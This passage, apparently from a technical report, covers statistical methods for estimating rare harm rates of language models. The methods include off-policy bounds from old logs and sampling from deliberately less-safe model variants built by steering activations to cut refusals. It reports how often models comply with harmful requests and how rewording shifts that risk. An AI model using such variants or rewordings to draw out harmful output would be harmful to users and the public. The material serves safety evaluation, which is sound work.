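Later work supports using the cautious version, which is the original method. *Evaluation of four gamma-based methods for calculating confidence intervals* compared it with three narrower variants on death rates in US counties. When there were few deaths and the age distribution was unusual, only the original method always kept its 95% coverage, although nobody has proved that it always will. *Behavioral event detection and rate estimation for autonomous vehicle evaluation* (2023) uses the same method for rare events in driving.

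In the running example, which has 39 harmful logs, the method gives an interval of 1.6% to 3.5%, close to the earlier 1.5% to 3.3%. The choice of method matters most when few or none of the heavily weighted logs are harmful.

The formula has to use the largest possible weight, which may be larger than any in the logs. If the old model gave full help once in 100,000 requests, the weight for full help would be 10,000 and the formula would give an upper limit of 300%, which is useless because a harm rate can't exceed 100%. The only limit left is that full answers can't harm more people than receive them.

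### Small biases and rare harms

A bias that shrinks towards zero as the logs accumulate can still be larger than the rate of a rare harm. Suppose the new model causes a certain harm 0.01% of the time. A soft-match method puts 3% of the total weight on answers the new model would not give, and those answers cause the harm 1% of the time. They add 0.03 percentage points, three times the true rate, so the estimate is about 0.04%.

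If $\varepsilon$ is the share of weight on the wrong answers, and those answers are $r$ times as harmful as the right ones, then

$$\frac{\text{bias}}{\text{true rate}}=\varepsilon\,(r-1).$$

Here $r$ is 100, so the relative bias is 0.03 × 99, or 297%. Si and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to $1/\sqrt n$ by default, which is about 3% for 1,100 logs. With 10,000 logs the bias would still be about as large as the true rate, and reducing it to below a tenth of the true rate would take nearly a million logs. Their proof that the estimate converges is correct, but it is of little use to a developer with 10,000 logs.

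The formula also shows that a small $\varepsilon$ can make a rare harm look several times more common than it is, but can't hide much of it. If the wrong answers are harmless, $r$ is zero and the estimate is only 3% too low in relative terms. This overestimate mostly affects a developer who has made a model safer, because the old model's harm would raise the estimate and conceal the improvement. A method can hide a danger only if it puts a large share of the weight on the wrong answers, as a fixed credit for mismatches or a wide kernel can.

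With $k$ harmful logs of equal weight, the relative standard error from chance is about $1/\sqrt k$, so a standard error of 10% requires 100 harmful logs. At a harm rate of 0.01%, it would take about a million responses from the new model itself to get that many harmful ones. If the harmful logs have a weight of 10, the old model produced such responses a tenth as often as the new model does, so the developer needs about ten million logs. An error of 0.03 percentage points from partial matches or a judge's false positives is small compared with a harm rate of 2.4%, but it is three times a harm rate of 0.01%.

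### Limits that need no further assumption

Now return to the version of the running example in which the old model never gave full help. Guarded help still contributes 0.4 percentage points to the new model's harm rate. If $h_{\text{full}}$ is the harm rate for full help,

$$V(\pi)=0.4\%+10\%\times h_{\text{full}},\qquad 0\le h_{\text{full}}\le 1,$$

so the new model's harm rate lies between 0.4% and 10.4%. Economists call these Manski bounds. Sampling error adds about 0.2 points at each end.

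Every method that returns a single number for this case has in effect chosen a value for $h_{\text{full}}$:

| Method | Estimate | Implied harm rate for full help |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weights | 0.4% | 0% |
| Self-normalised weights | 0.44% | 0.44% |
| Weight moved to the nearest answers (guarded help) | 0.5% | 1% |
| The judge from the earlier example | 1.4% | 10% |
| True value | 2.4% | 20% |

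The logs contain no evidence for choosing one row over another. With ordinary weights, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 0.6%, far from the true harm rate. The interval from 0.4% to 10.4% is less convenient, but it contains the true rate, and its width reflects how much the estimate depends on answers nobody has observed.

A wide interval can still show which model is more harmful. In this version, the old model's harm rate was 0.19% and the new model's is at least 0.4%, so the new model is more harmful however safe full help turns out to be. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) makes a similar point about medical treatments. Its bounds are informative when the group without coverage is small relative to the effect in everyone else.

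A few logs of full answers would also narrow the range for the new model's harm rate. If there were ten and none were harmful, $h_{\text{full}}$ would be at most 26% with 95% confidence, and the upper end of the range would fall from 10.4% to about 3%. If we know from outside the logs that full help is at least as dangerous as guarded help, the lower end rises to 0.5%.

### Narrowing the interval by assuming smooth outcomes

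Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, narrow such intervals by assuming that similar contexts have similar outcomes. For any one action, they assume that

$$|h(x_1)-h(x_2)|\le L\,d(x_1,x_2),$$

where $d$ is the distance between two contexts and $L$ is the most that the expected outcome can change per unit of distance. Their algorithm works as follows for each action:

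1. Separate the contexts in which the old policy sometimes took the action from those in which it never did.
2. Estimate the contribution of the covered contexts with ordinary importance weights.
3. Fit a smooth model $\hat h$ to the outcomes in the covered contexts.
4. For each uncovered context $x$, calculate the limits that every covered context $x_j$ implies, and keep the tightest:

$$\max_j\big[\hat h(x_j)-L\,d(x,x_j)\big]\;\le\;h(x)\;\le\;\min_j\big[\hat h(x_j)+L\,d(x,x_j)\big].$$

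5. Cut off any limit below 0 or above 1, average the limits using the new policy's probabilities, and add the result to the estimate from step 2.

Calculating the best limits requires only the distances between pairs of contexts. The uncovered contexts must also be consistent with each other, which seems to require a large optimisation, but Khan and colleagues prove that these extra conditions never tighten the limits. Any limit that reaches $x$ through another uncovered context covers a longer distance, so it is looser than the direct one.

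Soft matching compares requests, not answers, so it can estimate the harm from an answer only if the old model gave that answer to someone. Suppose the old model gave full help only to requests that a classifier scored at 0.5 or below for risk. In the logs, harm from full help rises steadily from 0% at a score of 0.25 to 5% at 0.5. The new model also gives full help to requests that score 0.6, and these answers make up 10% of its output. Its other answers contribute 0.4 percentage points to its harm rate.

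| $L$ | Harm from full help at a score of 0.6 | New model's harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3% to 7% | 0.7% to 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 0% to 10% | 0.4% to 1.4% |
| 1 | 0% to 15% | 0.4% to 1.9% |
| 2 | 0% to 25% | 0.4% to 2.9% |
| 5 | 0% to 55% | 0.4% to 5.9% |
| 9.5 or more | 0% to 100% | 0.4% to 10.4% |

If full help at a score of 0.6 harms 20% of users, the true rate is 2.4%. Harm then rises by 15 points over a distance of 0.1, so the assumption holds only if $L$ is at least 1.5, and the first three intervals in the table are wrong.

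The steepest slope in the logs is 0.2, which proves only that $L$ is at least 0.2. Khan and colleagues warn that outcomes may be much less smooth where there are no data. This is a particular concern with a safety rule, because somebody may have set the cutoff at 0.5 in the belief that harm rose sharply beyond it.

They advise against fixing $L$ in advance. A developer can instead work out how large $L$ could be before the decision changes, then ask whether that value is plausible. In this example the upper limit is 0.9% plus $L$ percentage points, so it stays within a release limit of 2% only if $L$ is at most 1.1. The true value of $L$ is higher than that, but a developer could think 1.1 a safe bound because it is more than five times the steepest slope in the logs.

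The framework also lets a developer assume that harm never falls as the risk score rises. In the example, this would raise the lower limit from 0.4% to 0.9% and leave the upper limit unchanged.

If the old model never gave full help to anyone, the smoothness would have to hold across answers. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) derives similar limits for policies that move a treatment outside the range the data support. It recommends an interval even where data exist but are very sparse, so that the result doesn't depend on a few unusual cases. For language models, relying on smoothness across answers brings back the problem that two answers can be close in an embedding but very different in harm.

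### Tests of the smoothness limits

Khan and colleagues first tested the method on a dataset for classifying yeast proteins. The old policy was a copy of the new one, except that it never took actions to which the new one gave a probability below 5%. The table shows how often the interval came within 0.01 of the true value.

| $L$ | 1,000 cases | 5,000 cases | 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0% | 0% |
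| 2 | 60% | 86% | 10% |
| 3 | 65% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 71% | 93% | 98% |
| No smoothness assumption | 75% | 96% | 99% |

When $L$ was too small, more data made this obvious because the fitted outcomes changed faster than $L$ allowed. The limits then contradicted each other, so there was no interval to report. This contradiction appears only when the logged cases break the assumption. In the risk-score example, an $L$ of 1 would pass the check and still give the wrong answer.

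The last row shows that sampling error matters too. Its assumption was certain to hold, yet with 1,000 cases a quarter of the intervals missed the true value. These are not confidence intervals, and Khan and colleagues leave open how to construct confidence intervals under smoothness.

The other test used visits to Yahoo's front page, where the outcome was a click on a featured article. Yahoo had chosen the articles at random, so the true click rates were available for comparison. Khan and colleagues created an old policy that showed only promising articles to users who seemed unlikely to click. They then evaluated policies that applied this restriction to fewer users, which left 4% to 17% of cases without coverage.

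With $L=1$, the intervals were 74% to 92% narrower than those with no smoothness assumption. A model that predicted the missing outcomes overestimated the click rates, and the intervals grew wider where its predictions were worse. With larger values of $L$, the intervals consistently overlapped the confidence intervals from the random data.

Both tests used few characteristics, eight for the yeast data and five for each Yahoo user. The typical error in the limits shrinks roughly like $n^{-1/(d+2)}$ for $d$ characteristics. Halving the error takes about 8 times as much data with one characteristic and 67 million times as much with 24. A single risk score or a few well-chosen features of a request are therefore more practical than a full text embedding.

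### Creating overlap with a less safe variant

For harm that a reader can see in the text, a developer can deliberately create the missing overlap. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, adjust a model's internal activity to make a variant that refuses less often. They sample responses from the variant and weight them back to the original model:

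$$\hat V(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x)}{q(a_i\mid x)}\,g(x,a_i),\qquad a_i\sim q(\cdot\mid x),$$

where $q$ is the variant, $\pi$ is the model under evaluation and $g$ is 1 for a harmful response. This is the same formula as for old logs, but the weights work in the developer's favour. Old logs contain too few dangerous answers, so each one gets a large weight. The variant produces too many, so each one gets a small weight.

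Suppose a model responds harmfully to a prompt once in 10,000 attempts, and the variant does so 10% of the time. With 500 samples from the model, there is a 95% chance of seeing no harmful response. The same number of samples from the variant would include about 50 harmful responses, with an average weight of 0.001. If those weights were all equal, the relative standard error would be about 14%. Sampling directly from the model would take about 500,000 samples to reach the same precision.

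The actual saving is far smaller because weights for whole texts are so uneven. Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and estimating probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. To make the weights less uneven, they blend the variant with the original model and switch to the original partway through a response. They then choose the settings that work best on a subset of the prompts.

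The main test used 313 harmful requests and five small open models. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely response complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. When the model was randomly sampled 10,000 times per request, it complied harmfully at least once for 74% of them. Estimates from 1,000 samples of the variant mostly agreed with the results from the 10,000 direct samples.

That comparison is weakest for the rarest harms. At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, the direct samples would contain one harmful response on average, and Angell and colleagues excluded requests whose samples contained none. Some of their estimates are as low as a few in a trillion, which no feasible amount of direct sampling could check.

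In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) found larger errors when they tested the method with 1,024 samples on Llama 3.1 8B. Their own method samples only from the original model. It pauses at intervals, copies the partial responses that seem most likely to become harmful, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights to keep the estimate unbiased.

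| Harm | Rate from direct sampling | Error with the less safe variant | Error with weighted ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 31% | 14% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 44% | 16% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 129% | 26% |

The errors are relative to the rate from 10,000 direct samples, and the estimates are averages over five runs. The sampled rate for illegal goods is based on about 25 harmful responses, so it could easily be off by a fifth. Single runs can be much less accurate than the average. In a separate test on toxic stories, with a true rate near 1 in 80,000, both methods' estimates varied between runs by more than their average.

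The same study widened the definition of harm after the samples had been drawn. Estimates that reused the variant's samples were up to 58% too low, while those from the best weighted-ensemble settings stayed within 3%. A variant that readily produces one kind of harm may hardly ever produce another, so reusing its samples can run into the same overlap problem as reusing the old model's logs.

### Extrapolating from a less safe variant

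Logit-path extrapolation also uses a less safe variant of the original model. It mixes the two models' scores for each possible next token, measures how often the mixture causes harm at several proportions, and extends the trend to the original model, without reweighting anything. The logarithm of the harm rate tends to follow a straight line as the original model's share increases. If the rate is 10% when the original model makes up 70% of the mixture, 1% at 80% and 0.1% at 90%, the line gives 0.01% for the original alone.

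Extrapolation was tested on Qwen 3 4B with 200 harmful requests. The test took requests that the model had not complied with in 100 attempts and tried to identify those it would comply with at least once in 100,000. Extrapolation did this as well as direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer attempts, and it did better than reweighting. This shows that extrapolation can separate riskier requests from safer ones, but it is weaker evidence that the estimated rates are accurate.

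*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reduces the labelling further, to one batch of responses from a setting where failures are common. It calculates the slope of the line from token probabilities recorded during generation. The estimate depends on that slope staying constant all the way to the original model. If the natural logarithm of the rate has curvature $c$, extending the line by a distance $\Delta$ misses a term of about $\tfrac12c\Delta^2$. With $\Delta=1$ and $c=-4.6$, the true rate would be a tenth of the estimate.

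A straight line can also mislead if the two models fail in different ways. Suppose the original model causes one kind of harm 0.001% of the time and another 0.01% of the time, but the variant is strongly prone only to the first. The measured trend would then reflect the first harm and give an estimate of about 0.001%, although the original model's total rate is 0.011%.

### From risky prompts to a harm rate

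These methods estimate the risk for given prompts, whereas a harm rate averages that risk over everything users ask. The prompts in these tests were mostly chosen because they were dangerous. Angell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest modelling ordinary prompts next. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also distinguishes the risk of a fixed query from the probability that a random input triggers a rare output.

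Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. Rephrasing often changed the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the most dangerous rewording raised Phi-4's estimated risk from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

The average harm rate can depend on a few prompts that a test set doesn't contain. If one prompt in 1,000 has a 10% risk and the rest have none, the harm rate is 0.01%. A random sample of 300 prompts has a 74% chance of missing every risky one, however precisely the developer measures the risk of each sampled prompt. Angell and colleagues predicted the worst risk among unseen prompts from a random 30% of their rewordings, but the unseen prompts came from the same collection.

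For harm that happens later, a less safe variant is useful only for estimating the weights. Sampling from it could reduce the samples needed to estimate how often each model gives full help. It could also show whether the old model was able to give full help.
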